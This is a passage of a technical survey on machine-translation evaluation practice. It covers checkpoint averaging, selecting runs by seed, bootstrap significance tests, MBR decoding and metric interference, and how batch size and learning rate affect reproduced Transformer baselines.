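They take this to mean that merging works when the checkpoints' errors complement each other, but a weaker condition is enough. The right side minus the left equals the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)ᵀH(δᵢ − δⱼ) over all pairs of checkpoints, which is positive whenever the loss curves upward in every direction and the checkpoints are not all identical. So within this approximation, the averaged model always has a lower loss than the checkpoints do on average. It beats the best checkpoint only if their errors cancel. If the errors were independent and centred on zero, averaging would cut the expected excess loss to 1/K of a single checkpoint's. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their error, so the real benefit is smaller.

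The errors do not cancel while the model is still improving quickly. Checkpoints at 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 are all below the best value of 2. Their mean, 1.6, has a loss of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the last checkpoint alone, so averaging has undone some of the training.

Averaging also resembles a lower learning rate. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show this by rewriting the average in terms of the updates between checkpoints. Take four checkpoints, where θ₀ is the first and training then subtracts the updates g₁, g₂ and g₃ in turn. Their mean is

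θ̂ = θ₀ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃

Each update counts for less in the average than the one before it, as if the learning rate were falling linearly. The resemblance is only approximate, because a run with a falling learning rate would pass through different parameters and compute different updates. But it suggests that averaging should help most when the learning rate is still high at the end of training.

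### Ensembles and moving averages

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, not their parameters. At each step of a translation, every model computes probabilities for the next token, and the decoder averages them. Four models need about four times the computation of one, but they can come from separate training runs. Averaging parameters across separate runs usually fails because two networks can store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging them then loses it. It can work when the runs share a beginning. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (Popel and Bojar, 2018) suggests splitting a run into copies that continue from different positions in the training data. In preliminary tests, averaging across such copies helped a little more than ordinary checkpoint averaging.

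An exponential moving average is a second copy of the parameters that the training program keeps and regularly updates:

θ̄ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ̄

An exponential moving average with α set to 0.1 gives the newest parameters a weight of 10%, the previous ones 9%, the ones before those 8.1%, and so on. Old parameters lose weight gradually instead of dropping out of a window. This method needs no stored checkpoints, but researchers must choose α before the run. If they save checkpoints instead, they can try many windows afterwards.

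Evidence conflicts on whether equal or exponential weights work better. Tian and colleagues merged checkpoints of a language model and got an average benchmark score of 63.95 with equal weights and 63.01 with exponential ones. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) found no consistent difference, and on translation the two methods scored 31.43 and 31.46 BLEU. Ajroldi and colleagues tuned both methods, so a poorly chosen α may explain why exponential weights did worse in Tian and colleagues' study.

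### Choices that a paper can leave out

Readers can't reproduce checkpoint averaging if a paper reports only that it was done. They also need to know how many checkpoints were averaged, how far apart they were, whether they were the last or the best ones, and how they were weighted.

Vaswani and colleagues reported averaging the last 5 checkpoints for the base Transformer, saved every 10 minutes, and the last 20 for the big one. Assuming the same interval for both models, these windows cover about 7.5% of the base model's training steps and 4% of the big model's at the reported training speeds. Ajroldi and colleagues later found that a window of about 1% of training reached a target score fastest on a range of tasks, although that window may not give the best final quality.

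The paper's ablation experiments treat all variants of the model alike, using averaging for none of them. But the paper never gives the same model's score on the same test set with and without averaging, so we don't know how much averaging contributed to its published scores.

Popel and Bojar got slightly better results from averaging checkpoints an hour apart than from averaging checkpoints 10 minutes apart, as one would expect if distant checkpoints share less of their error. The best number of checkpoints to average depended on the stage of training. Early on, when scores were rising fast, averaging only a few worked better. After several days, 16 seemed slightly better than 8, though they did not test whether the difference was significant.

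Gao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which checkpoints to average on German-English, using 160,000 training pairs. They first averaged the checkpoint with the lowest development-set perplexity with the ones saved just before it. As they added more checkpoints, BLEU rose at first, then fell as older and worse ones entered the average. They then ranked all checkpoints by development perplexity and averaged the top K. This made the choice of K much less important, because even the fortieth-best checkpoint was reasonably good.

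Gao and colleagues tried giving better checkpoints more weight, taking an extra step along the saved gradients, and learning the weights on the development set, but none of these schemes clearly beat the plain mean. To see why, they tried a grid of weights for three good checkpoints and found that BLEU was nearly the same everywhere, except where one checkpoint had almost all the weight. So most mixtures of good checkpoints are better than a single checkpoint, and the choice of mixture makes little difference. For a fair comparison, it matters much more whether both systems use averaging at all.

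These curves show BLEU on the test set. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it is not critical, because they wanted to understand the parameter space, not to set a record. That is reasonable if the curves are used only for their shape. But a paper that chose K from the peak of such a curve and reported that score would be tuning on the test set. Researchers do tune the number of checkpoints, as in the dynamic convolution paper.

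### Measured gains

Popel and Bojar trained the big Transformer on 58 million English-Czech sentence pairs and tracked its BLEU score with and without checkpoint averaging. The averaged model was almost always ahead, usually by about 0.2 BLEU, though in some set-ups the gain was more than 1 point. Averaging also made the score fluctuate less from one checkpoint to the next, so the result depended less on when they stopped training. On Chinese-English, with 17 million pairs, Gao and colleagues found that averaging could add 0.4 BLEU.

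The largest gain comes from a recurrent network. In *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) trained translation systems on United Nations documents and saved a checkpoint every 30,000 steps. The best single checkpoint scored 49.68 BLEU. Averaging the last 4 checkpoints raised the score to 51.13, and averaging the last 8 raised it to 51.35. An ensemble of the last 4 scored about the same, 51.38, but it translated about 200 words per second, compared with 860 for the averaged model, and needed seven times the memory.

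Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues later thought the benefit was an artifact of Adadelta, the optimiser they had used. When they switched to Adam, their single models were better and averaging seemed obsolete. The choice of optimiser may explain why the gain in 2016 was so large, but averaging can also help models trained with Adam. Popel and Bojar, like Vaswani and colleagues, trained their Transformers with Adam, and they still gained from averaging.

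### Averaging only one of the systems

The scores of 49.68 and 51.35 come from the same network and training data. If a group had added a component that did nothing, then compared the average of the new system's last 8 checkpoints with the old system's best single checkpoint, it would have reported a gain of about 1.7 BLEU.

The main comparison in the same paper has a milder version of this problem. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues compared neural systems with phrase-based ones in 30 translation directions. All the neural scores came from ensembles of the last four checkpoints, which they say improved quality by up to 2 BLEU, while the phrase-based systems had no equivalent step. For directions involving Chinese, the neural systems led by 7 to 9 points, so ensembling cannot explain the result. Where the two were close, ensembling could have determined which scored higher.

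This can happen by accident. In Tensor2Tensor, the toolkit that Popel and Bojar used, averaging is a separate script that users run after training. A group that re-runs the Transformer and forgets this script gets a baseline that is a few tenths of a point too weak. If it then averages checkpoints for its own system, it wrongly credits the difference to the new method. A group can also make the opposite mistake and understate its own result by comparing a new model without averaging to the published 27.3.

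Averaging can also change a comparison when both systems receive it, because some systems gain more than others. In *Fine-tuning on Clean Data for End-to-End Speech Translation*, Di Gangi, Dessì and colleagues (2018) built a system that translates English speech into German text. They trained it on different sequences of datasets, starting with either the full data or a cleaned version and continuing on cleaner data. For each model, they averaged those of the last 10 checkpoints that were within 0.5 BLEU of the best.

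| Training data, in order | Best checkpoint | Averaged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, then cleaned once | 10.26 | 10.46 | 0.20 |
| Cleaned once, then cleaned twice | 9.71 | 10.42 | 0.71 |
| Full, then cleaned twice | 10.63 | 10.90 | 0.27 |
| Full, cleaned once, cleaned twice | 10.41 | 10.78 | 0.37 |
| The same three, with a falling learning rate | 10.50 | 10.59 | 0.09 |

Without averaging, the model in the first row beats the one in the second by 0.55 BLEU. With averaging on both sides, its lead shrinks to 0.04. If Di Gangi and colleagues had averaged only the second model's checkpoints, that model would have won by 0.16. In the last two rows, a falling learning rate appears to raise the score by 0.09 without averaging and lower it by 0.19 with averaging. These differences are small, and the scores come from the same 1,000 sentences that determined which checkpoints to average, so they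 are weak evidence about the training methods. But they show that researchers can reach different conclusions from the same runs by changing how they handle the checkpoints.

### When the learning rate has already fallen

The smallest gain in the table, 0.09, came from the model with a decaying learning rate. As the learning rate approaches zero, the updates shrink and the last checkpoints become nearly identical, so averaging them changes little. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) observed in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* that models with averaging need less learning-rate decay, because averaging already reduces the noise.

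Ajroldi and colleagues tested the effect on a speech recogniser, training it with a constant learning rate, with one that fell to half its peak, and with one that fell to zero. Averaging improved the final model substantially when the learning rate decayed little or not at all, but barely helped when it fell to zero.

After an initial rise, the original Transformer's learning rate falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. It is still at 20% of its peak when training ends for the base model, and about 12% for the big one, which leaves some noise for averaging to remove. A re-run with a schedule that ends at zero should therefore gain less from averaging than the 2017 model did.

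Averaging may still improve a well-tuned model slightly. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a big Transformer on WMT data with a well-tuned optimiser and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero. Averaging raised its validation score from 31.16 to 31.43 BLEU over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.06. The comparison slightly favours averaging, because they tuned the averaging window but kept the baseline's settings fixed. On most of their seven tasks, averaging without learning-rate decay did worse than ordinary decay, so it could not replace a good schedule.

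### Checkpoint merging in language models

Developers of large language models now use the same technique, usually calling it checkpoint merging. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released model that is a weighted mean of its last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. The checkpoints were only 25 training steps apart, but each step covered about 64 million tokens. The merged model was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints alone.

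In this research, averaging is often the method under test, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the baseline. But averaging has a similar effect to learning-rate decay, so the baseline should at least use decay. Otherwise the averaged model is being compared with one that hasn't finished training.

Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance report both kinds of comparison. Merging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 31.1 to 36.6, and a 100-billion-parameter model's score from 54.3 to 61.6. These large gains are over checkpoints that had not yet gone through decay. In a stricter test, the researchers split a run in two and trained both branches on another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and the other with decay. Merging checkpoints from the constant-rate branch gave a better model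 than decay early on and a comparable one later. So merging can let developers skip the decay phase, but this test doesn't show that it produces a better final model.

Their experiments also show that the unstated choices still matter at this scale. After training, a merge of 3 checkpoints scored nearly a point lower than a merge of 15. Early in training, merging checkpoints that were too far apart gave worse results than not merging.

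Tian and colleagues claim that merging checkpoints improves on decaying the learning rate. They continued training one language model on 400 billion tokens, either with a decaying learning rate or with a constant one followed by merging. The merged model averaged 63.95 on the benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the model trained with decay. They did not merge the checkpoints of this baseline, but they found no improvement from merging in other runs with decay, which makes it less likely that merging would have improved the baseline.

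Selection is a bigger concern because Tian and colleagues report each method at the checkpoint with the highest average benchmark score. They tried several merging windows, so merging had more chances to score high by luck. The merged model also had a slightly higher language-modelling loss than the baseline (0.697 against 0.675), so its advantage depends on the measure.

In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compared merged models with the checkpoint they would otherwise have released. Merging brought small gains on German, and they did not consider it decisive for the model's ability. Their main training ended with the learning rate at a hundredth of its peak, which may explain why the gains were small.

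Plain averaging has become a baseline for new merging methods. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses the equal-weight mean of recent checkpoints as its standard comparison, so its reported gains exclude any improvement from ordinary averaging.

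## Choosing which checkpoint or run to report

Researchers usually have several scores to choose from for the same system. One training run produces many checkpoints, a careful group trains with several seeds, and each decoding setting gives another score. A group that reports the highest of these scores gains a few tenths of a BLEU point by chance.

### What picking the best adds

Suppose a group trains one system n times with different seeds, and the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A single run scores μ on average. The best of n runs scores, on average,

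μ + mₙσ, where mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one run lands there and the other n − 1 land below it. The value of mₙ is about 0.85 for 3 runs, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. If the standard deviation is 0.2 BLEU, the best run beats the average by 0.17, 0.31 and 0.37 points. So a group that adds a useless component, trains the system ten times and compares its best score with a single baseline run should expect a gain of 0.31 BLEU.

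Choosing among checkpoints from one run inflates the score less, because they share much of their error. If every pair of checkpoints has correlation c, the expected lead of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − c). At a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 checkpoints beats the average by 0.19 points, compared with 0.37 if they were uncorrelated.

These figures assume that the group chooses by the same score it reports. The accepted practice is to choose on the development set and report the winner's test score. Let ρ be the correlation between development and test scores across runs, and let μ and σ now describe the test scores. The expected test score of the chosen run is then

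μ + ρmₙσ

If development and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 across runs, choosing the best of ten runs by development score raises the expected test score by 0.15 points, compared with 0.31 points when choosing by test score.

Some seeds do produce a better model, and the gain from development-set selection reflects only that real difference. With test-set selection, about half of the 0.31-point gain in this example is luck and would disappear on a new text.

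Selecting runs on the development set can still make a comparison unfair. If a group trains the new system ten times and the baseline once, the new system may really be 0.15 points better, but the baseline would probably have gained as much from ten runs. This matters when a paper credits the gain to its architecture, though not to someone who only wants a good translation system.

### How much runs vary

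Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, measured this variation on a large scale. They spent more than 250,000 GPU hours training recurrent networks on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. They trained each configuration four times, saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes and kept the one with the highest BLEU on newstest2013. For each configuration they report the mean, the standard deviation and the best run on that same text. Four of their encoders show how much depends on which figure a paper prints:

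| Encoder | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: two layers, one in each direction | 21.78 | 0.05 | 21.83 |
| Four layers, two in each direction | 21.85 | 0.32 | 22.23 |
| Four layers in one direction, source reversed | 21.32 | 0.42 | 21.89 |
| Eight layers with residual connections | 19.23 | 1.96 | 21.97 |

All three alternatives beat the baseline if we compare best runs, but only one does if we compare means, and its lead falls from 0.40 to 0.07. The eight-layer encoder is the extreme case. It uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output to make deep networks easier to train, but Britz and colleagues say that only one of its four runs converged. Its best run looks like a small improvement, although anyone who trained this model once would probably have got a much worse system than the baseline.

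Comparing best runs favors the less stable system, even when both systems have the same number of runs. The best of four normal draws is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the less stable system has the larger standard deviation.

The standard deviations are uncertain too. In their beam search experiments, Britz and colleagues tested the baseline with a length penalty of 0.5 instead of 0.6. The mean hardly changed, at 21.71, but the standard deviation was 0.25, five times the 0.05 in the table. With only four runs, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation runs from about 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, so a true value between 0.14 and 0.19 would be compatible with both measurements.

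Other experiments found standard deviations below and above that range: about 0.06 BLEU for Ajroldi and colleagues' big Transformers, and 0.3 to 0.5 for most of Sennrich and Zhang's low-data systems. A standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU is a reasonable working figure for a system trained on a few million sentence pairs, but it may be far too low for a small dataset.

Britz and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint using the same text on which they report scores, so their scores also reflect some selection among checkpoints. This matters little for their comparisons, since they treated every configuration the same way. It may slightly favour slow models, which take longer to train for the same number of steps and so have more checkpoints to choose from, because one was saved every half hour.

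### What a significance test leaves out

A paper can report a gain as statistically significant even if it would vanish with another seed. The usual test in machine translation is the paired bootstrap, which Philipp Koehn proposed for the field in 2004. It takes the two systems' translations of one test set and draws sentences from that set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. It then computes both systems' BLEU scores on the sample, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. If the new system scores higher on at least 95% of the samples, researchers call its lead significant.

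The pairing makes the test sensitive because both systems translate the same sentences, so a sample of unusually hard ones lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. But the two trained models stay fixed while the sentences change from sample to sample. A significant result is therefore evidence that one model would also beat the other on similar text, but not that the method would still score higher after retraining both systems.

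Suppose two groups train the same system with different seeds, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 0.28. If the bootstrap estimate of the uncertainty from the choice of sentences is 0.2, any difference above 0.39 is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Two runs of the same system differ by that much about one time in six. The bootstrap result isn't an error in these cases, since one of the two models may well be better, but the method can't be the reason because both groups used the same one.

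Jonathan Clark and colleagues raised this problem in 2011, before neural systems became standard. Tuning a statistical system gave different results each time, so Clark and colleagues recommended repeating the tuning for every system and including the variation in the test.

Britz and colleagues accounted for variation between seeds by using a t-test that treats each training run as one observation. For example, they compared two types of recurrent cell and found that the LSTM scored 22.22 on average and the GRU 21.78. The gap is more than five times the larger standard deviation, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it. But the test treats newstest2013 as fixed, so it doesn't measure how the result would change with other sentences.

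Many papers give less detail than either test would need. In *GTRANS*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2022) combine the outputs of several Transformer layers instead of using only the top one, and report gains significant at p < 0.05 on all their benchmarks. Their description of the evaluation names neither the significance test nor the number of training runs. On newstest2014 English-German, their model scores 30.01, against 29.22 for a Transformer they trained. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per run, seed noise is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.79. The model's 0.59 lead over the two best rival methods, both at 29.42, is somewhat less secure.

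In the same paper, Yang and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the best validation performance for systems that translate one language pair, but average the last five checkpoints for multilingual systems. Either rule is fair if it applies to every system in the comparison. But averaging removes some of the noise that picking the best checkpoint benefits from, so the paper's bilingual and multilingual gains are not measured in quite the same way.

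### Dynamic convolutions

The Transformer's self-attention compares each word with every other word in the sentence. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions*, tested whether translation needs this comparison. In their design, the output at position i is a weighted average over a window of neighbouring positions:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢ₊ⱼ

In a lightweight convolution, the weights wⱼ are the same at every position once training ends. In a dynamic convolution, a small linear layer computes them from the current word's vector xᵢ alone. The window grows from 3 positions in the lowest layer to 31 in the upper ones. These sizes don't depend on the length of the sentence, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to that length, while in self-attention it grows with the square.

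Wu and colleagues describe their selection procedure unusually clearly. They trained each configuration with three seeds and reported the test score of the seed with the highest development BLEU. They also used the development set to tune the number of checkpoints to average and the length penalty, which corrects beam search's bias towards short translations. Experiments by Britz and colleagues suggest how much the penalty can matter, as their recurrent baseline scored 21.57 without one and 21.80 with the better of two values.

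The abstract announces a new state of the art of 29.7 BLEU on English-German. The size of the gain depends entirely on the baseline:

| Test set | Self-attention baseline | Baseline BLEU | Dynamic convolution BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, newstest2014 | Original Transformer, 2017 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 1.3 |
| English-German, newstest2014 | Re-run by Ott and colleagues, 2018 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 0.4 |
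| English-German, newstest2013 | Their own, mean of three seeds | 26.9 | 26.9 | 0.0 |
| English-French, newstest2014 | Original Transformer, 2017 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 2.2 |
| English-French, newstest2014 | Re-run by Ott and colleagues, 2018 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| German-English, IWSLT (TED talks) | Their own | 34.4 | 35.2 | 0.8 |
| Chinese-English, newstest2017 | Their own | 23.8 | 24.4 | 0.6 |

Ott and colleagues had already gained 0.9 of the 1.3 points on English-German by retraining the Transformer with a better recipe, so most of the gain did not come from convolutions. Selection can explain part of the remaining 0.4. With a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, choosing the best of three on the development set adds at most 0.17 on average, and less if development and test scores are imperfectly correlated. Ordinary noise could account for the rest, since single runs of two equally good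 systems would differ by 0.4 or more about 16% of the time.

The newstest2013 result is better evidence about the architecture because it compares means over three seeds and Wu and colleagues trained both models themselves. But the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, so with three runs each the data can't rule out a true difference of about 0.3 in either direction. The dynamic model in this comparison is also slightly smaller than the one that scored 29.7, with 200 million parameters instead of 213 million. The table of newstest2014 results lists no self-attention model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, so there is no controlled baseline for the score in the abstract.

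The gains on IWSLT and Chinese-English are controlled, and Wu and colleagues state the same three-seed rule for every configuration, so selection should help the baseline and the proposed model about equally. At a standard deviation of 0.2, gains of 0.8 and 0.6 would be hard to attribute to chance. But the paper reports no standard deviations for these two datasets, and IWSLT has only 160,000 training pairs, so its runs may vary more. The IWSLT baseline could also have been stronger, since the two extra dropout options in the UniDrop experiments were enough to raise an ordinary Transformer's score above 35.2.

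The record score is the paper's weakest claim. Its argument that good translation does not require self-attention holds if the dynamic model merely matches self-attention, which it does on newstest2013. The dynamic model also translated that test set 20% faster, at 62.6 sentences per second against 52.1, and this advantage does not depend on the choice of seed.

### Choosing translations by the metric that scores them

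Current systems often make the selection sentence by sentence. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a model generates a set C of candidate translations for one sentence. A metric u then compares each candidate with all the others, as if they were reference translations, and the system outputs the one with the highest average:

ŷ = argmax over h in C of (1/|C|) Σ u(h, r), summing over every r in C

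A simpler method, quality estimation (QE) decoding, picks the candidate with the highest score on a metric that needs no reference. Both methods usually use a learned metric, such as COMET or MetricX.

The earlier arithmetic applies here, with the metric as the development set and human judgement as the test set. Selection raises the metric score by the full amount, but it improves the translations only in proportion to how well the metric agrees with human ratings among candidates for the same sentence. With 128 candidates, mₙ is about 2.6. Because the system makes a new selection for every sentence, metric errors that would otherwise cancel over a whole test set all push the average score in the same direction.

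Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. They took a translation model with 7 billion parameters and had it generate 20 candidates for each sentence of the WMT 2023 English-Chinese test set. They then compared MBR decoding with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
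|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

BLEURT is another learned metric. A paper that used COMET both to choose and to evaluate would report a gain of 1.16 points. According to an earlier study that Pombal and colleagues cite, when the COMET gap is that large, people normally prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU fell by more than four points. BLEU also penalises harmless changes of wording, so the fall does not prove that the translations got worse, but the two scores can't both be good measures of the change.

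Evaluating with a different learned metric is the usual remedy, but it only partly works. Learned metrics tend to share errors because most have similar designs and training data. In the same experiment, MBR decoding with COMET also improved the scores from MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. A separate test set removes the effect of luck with particular sentences, but a metric that overrates a certain style will overrate it in new sentences too. This bias also remains when researchers use a learned metric to choose a checkpoint on the development set and then report the same metric on the test set.

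Automatic scores can improve when human ratings do not. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 candidates per sentence with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many different metrics. Every reference-based metric gave its best score to the translations it had selected. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, translations selected with a single metric were not generally better than those from greedy decoding. For some combinations of metric and language they were significantly worse, even where other learned metrics had scored them significantly better.

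In one example, from a Chinese story, a customer asks whether an online order has been shipped, and the seller answers that it will go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET selected a fluent English version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that errors like this survive because MBR decoding with such metrics compares candidates only with each other, not with the source sentence. If many candidates contain the same mistake, they raise one another's scores.

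Earlier studies had found that people prefer MBR output to greedy output. Kovacs and colleagues think that selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that language models are now fluent enough without it. Their study used one translation model and a single rater for each translation, so its results may not hold for other systems. As a partial remedy, they chose the candidate with the best average rank across many metrics, and raters found this output significantly better than greedy output. Metrics that make different errors are less likely to agree on a bad translation.

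Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the scores instead. Their method, MintAdjust, learns from systems that did not use the affected metric how to predict its scores from those of other metrics. It then predicts scores for the systems that did use it. On the WMT 2024 data, MintAdjust ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. Because it relies on the other metrics, it can't remove an error that all of them share.

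Metrics can also influence a system during training, where the effect seems milder. Pombal and colleagues used each of three metrics to pick 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest, so the scores could not be used to tell which selection was best. But all three models beat one trained on a random sample on nearly every metric, including BLEU, which suggests that selecting the data brought a real improvement.

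Training directly on a metric's scores may be riskier. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came first in the automatic ranking at WMT 2025 but placed lower in the human evaluation, was trained by reinforcement learning on scores from XCOMET-XXL and from a language model given the GEMBA evaluation prompt. The organisers' automatic ranking used similar metrics: a smaller XCOMET model and two other language models with a GEMBA prompt. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this similarity may explain the drop.

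The drop varied greatly between languages. On English-Korean, Shy-hunyuan-MT shared the top group with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation. On English-Japanese, it fell to between eighth and twelfth. On English to Egyptian Arabic, human judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100, while GPT-4.1 received 77.0 despite a much lower automatic rank. Training on related metrics probably does not fully explain the Arabic result. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and reference-free metrics would probably miss this mistake even if the system had not trained on them.

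Researchers are now replacing learned metrics with large language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a Cohere translation model, reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well with human evaluation. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol to rate adequacy and fluency without a reference. It also uses the WMT 2026 test set, which came out after Cohere had finished building the model, so Cohere could not have used that test set to choose a checkpoint.

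A language model judge can cause the same inflation if it both selects and evaluates the output. When Pombal and colleagues used an open judge model, Prometheus 2, for MBR decoding from Chinese to English, its own rating of the output rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78. In the University of Amsterdam's WMT 2026 entry, language models vote on pairs of candidates. Wu and colleagues report that this voting clearly beat a method that scores each candidate separately on the 2025 benchmark. If a related language model judged that comparison, shared preferences could explain part of the improvement, so it would be worth checking against human ratings.

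## Re-implementation: the same architecture with a better recipe

In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues at Facebook retrained the big Transformer and beat its published scores by 0.9 BLEU on English-German and 2.2 on English-French without changing the architecture. They wanted to speed up training. They kept the original dropout rates and beam search but changed the batch size, learning rate, numerical precision and length of training. Each of these four settings can affect a baseline's score, and papers often describe them only briefly.

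### Batch size, learning rate and the number of GPUs

Larger batches make the optimiser's updates less noisy. A batch 16 times as large averages over 16 times as many tokens, which cuts the typical error to about a quarter. The optimiser can then safely take larger steps, so researchers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size. But each pass through the data then contains fewer updates.

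Popel and Bojar cite a formula for the size of the random fluctuations in training:

g = ε(N/B − 1)

Here ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. Since N is much larger than B, the noise is roughly proportional to ε/B. Too much noise can make training collapse, and the threshold can be sharp. On one GPU, Popel and Bojar's big Transformer trained well with batches of 1,450 tokens, but with 1,400 its BLEU score dropped after two hours and recovered only slowly. Raising the batch size from 1,450 to 2,000 made almost no difference, but the base model kept benefiting from larger batches up to about 4,500 tokens. The base model took 7 hours to pass 18 BLEU with batches of 3,000 tokens, and about three days with 1,500.

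The learning rate mattered less, as long as it stayed within a safe range. Values from 0.05 to 0.25 gave nearly the same results as 0.20, the default in their toolkit, Tensor2Tensor. At 0.01 the model learned noticeably more slowly, and at 0.30 its score fell almost to zero and never recovered. Doubling the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, prevented this collapse.

A group can also change the batch size without meaning to. Tensor2Tensor users set it per GPU, so with identical settings, a run on eight GPUs uses eight times as many tokens per step as a run on one. Popel and Bojar trained the big model on English-Czech with 1,500 tokens per GPU and recorded when its score passed 25.6 BLEU and stayed above it:

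| GPUs | Tokens per step | Hours | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | more than 600 | more than 9,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 203 | 4,644 |
| 6 | 9,000 | 56 | 2,706 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 40 | 2,728 |

Eight GPUs process text faster than two, but here they also needed 41% less text to reach the same score. Part of the explanation is the learning-rate schedule, which in the original Transformer is

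learning rate = d^(−1/2) × min(s^(−1/2), s × w^(−3/2))

where d is the length of the model's vectors, s the number of steps so far and w the number of warm-up steps. The schedule counts steps, not tokens. After the same amount of text, a run on eight GPUs has taken one eighth as many steps as a run on one. Once both are past the warm-up, its learning rate is therefore √8, or about 2.8, times as high.

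So a group that copies every setting from a paper but has two GPUs instead of eight is using a different recipe. Its baseline will probably be too weak unless the group trains it for much longer. The figures in the table measure speed, though, and smaller batches may eventually reach the same quality. Popel and Bojar stopped the one-GPU run after 25 days, before it had clearly passed the threshold.

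### When to stop training

When researchers stop training before their models have finished improving, one model can score higher than another just because it trains faster. With 58 million sentence pairs, Popel and Bojar's big Transformer was still improving after a week on eight GPUs. They point out that many papers give no stopping rule, and that others give a number of steps without showing how close the model was to its best. When they tried early stopping, which ends a run when the development score no longer rises, runs that differed only in their seed stopped at very different times and with very different scores.

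The choice of when to stop training can determine which system is reported as better. In Popel and Bojar's experiments on eight GPUs, the big model took 18 hours to clearly overtake the base model, which used batches three times as large. In another test, they trained with five times the default learning rate and a longer warm-up. This model was about 3 BLEU behind the default after 8 hours but level with it after three or four days.

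### Matching the original Transformer

Ott and colleagues first checked that their re-implementation could reproduce the original result. They trained the big model on the same 4.5 million English-German pairs, with the same batch size of about 25,000 tokens, and stopped when its perplexity on newstest2013 reached 4.32, close to the 4.33 that Vaswani and colleagues had reported. Both models scored 26.4 BLEU on newstest2013 without checkpoint averaging, which suggests that the later gains do not come from an accidental change to the architecture. However, the re-implementation needed 192,000 updates and the original 300,000, a difference that Ott and colleagues do not explain.

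They then made training faster, one change at a time, and always stopped at the same perplexity:

| Set-up | Tokens per batch | Updates | Minutes | BLEU, newstest2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-implementation, 8 GPUs | 25,000 | 192,000 | 1,429 | 26.4 |
| With 16-bit arithmetic | 25,000 | 193,000 | 495 | 26.7 |
| With larger batches | 402,000 | 13,700 | 447 | 26.7 |
| With twice the learning rate | 402,000 | 9,600 | 311 | 26.5 |
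| The same on 128 GPUs, with faster communication | 402,000 | 9,700 | 32 | 26.5 |

Computers normally store a network's numbers in 32 bits. Suitable GPUs calculate several times faster with 16 bits, but the smallest positive number in that format is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes zero and its parameter does not change. Multiplying the loss by a large factor prevents this by enlarging every gradient in the same proportion. The program then converts the gradients to 32 bits, divides them by the factor and updates a 32-bit copy of the parameters. Ott and colleagues' program lowers the factor whenever a number becomes too large for the 16-bit format, and raises it after 2,000 updates without an overflow.

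To make larger batches fit on eight GPUs, they added up the gradients from 16 ordinary batches before each update. At the original learning rate, training then needed about 5.5 billion tokens to reach the target, up from 4.8 billion. Doubling the learning rate cut this to 3.9 billion.

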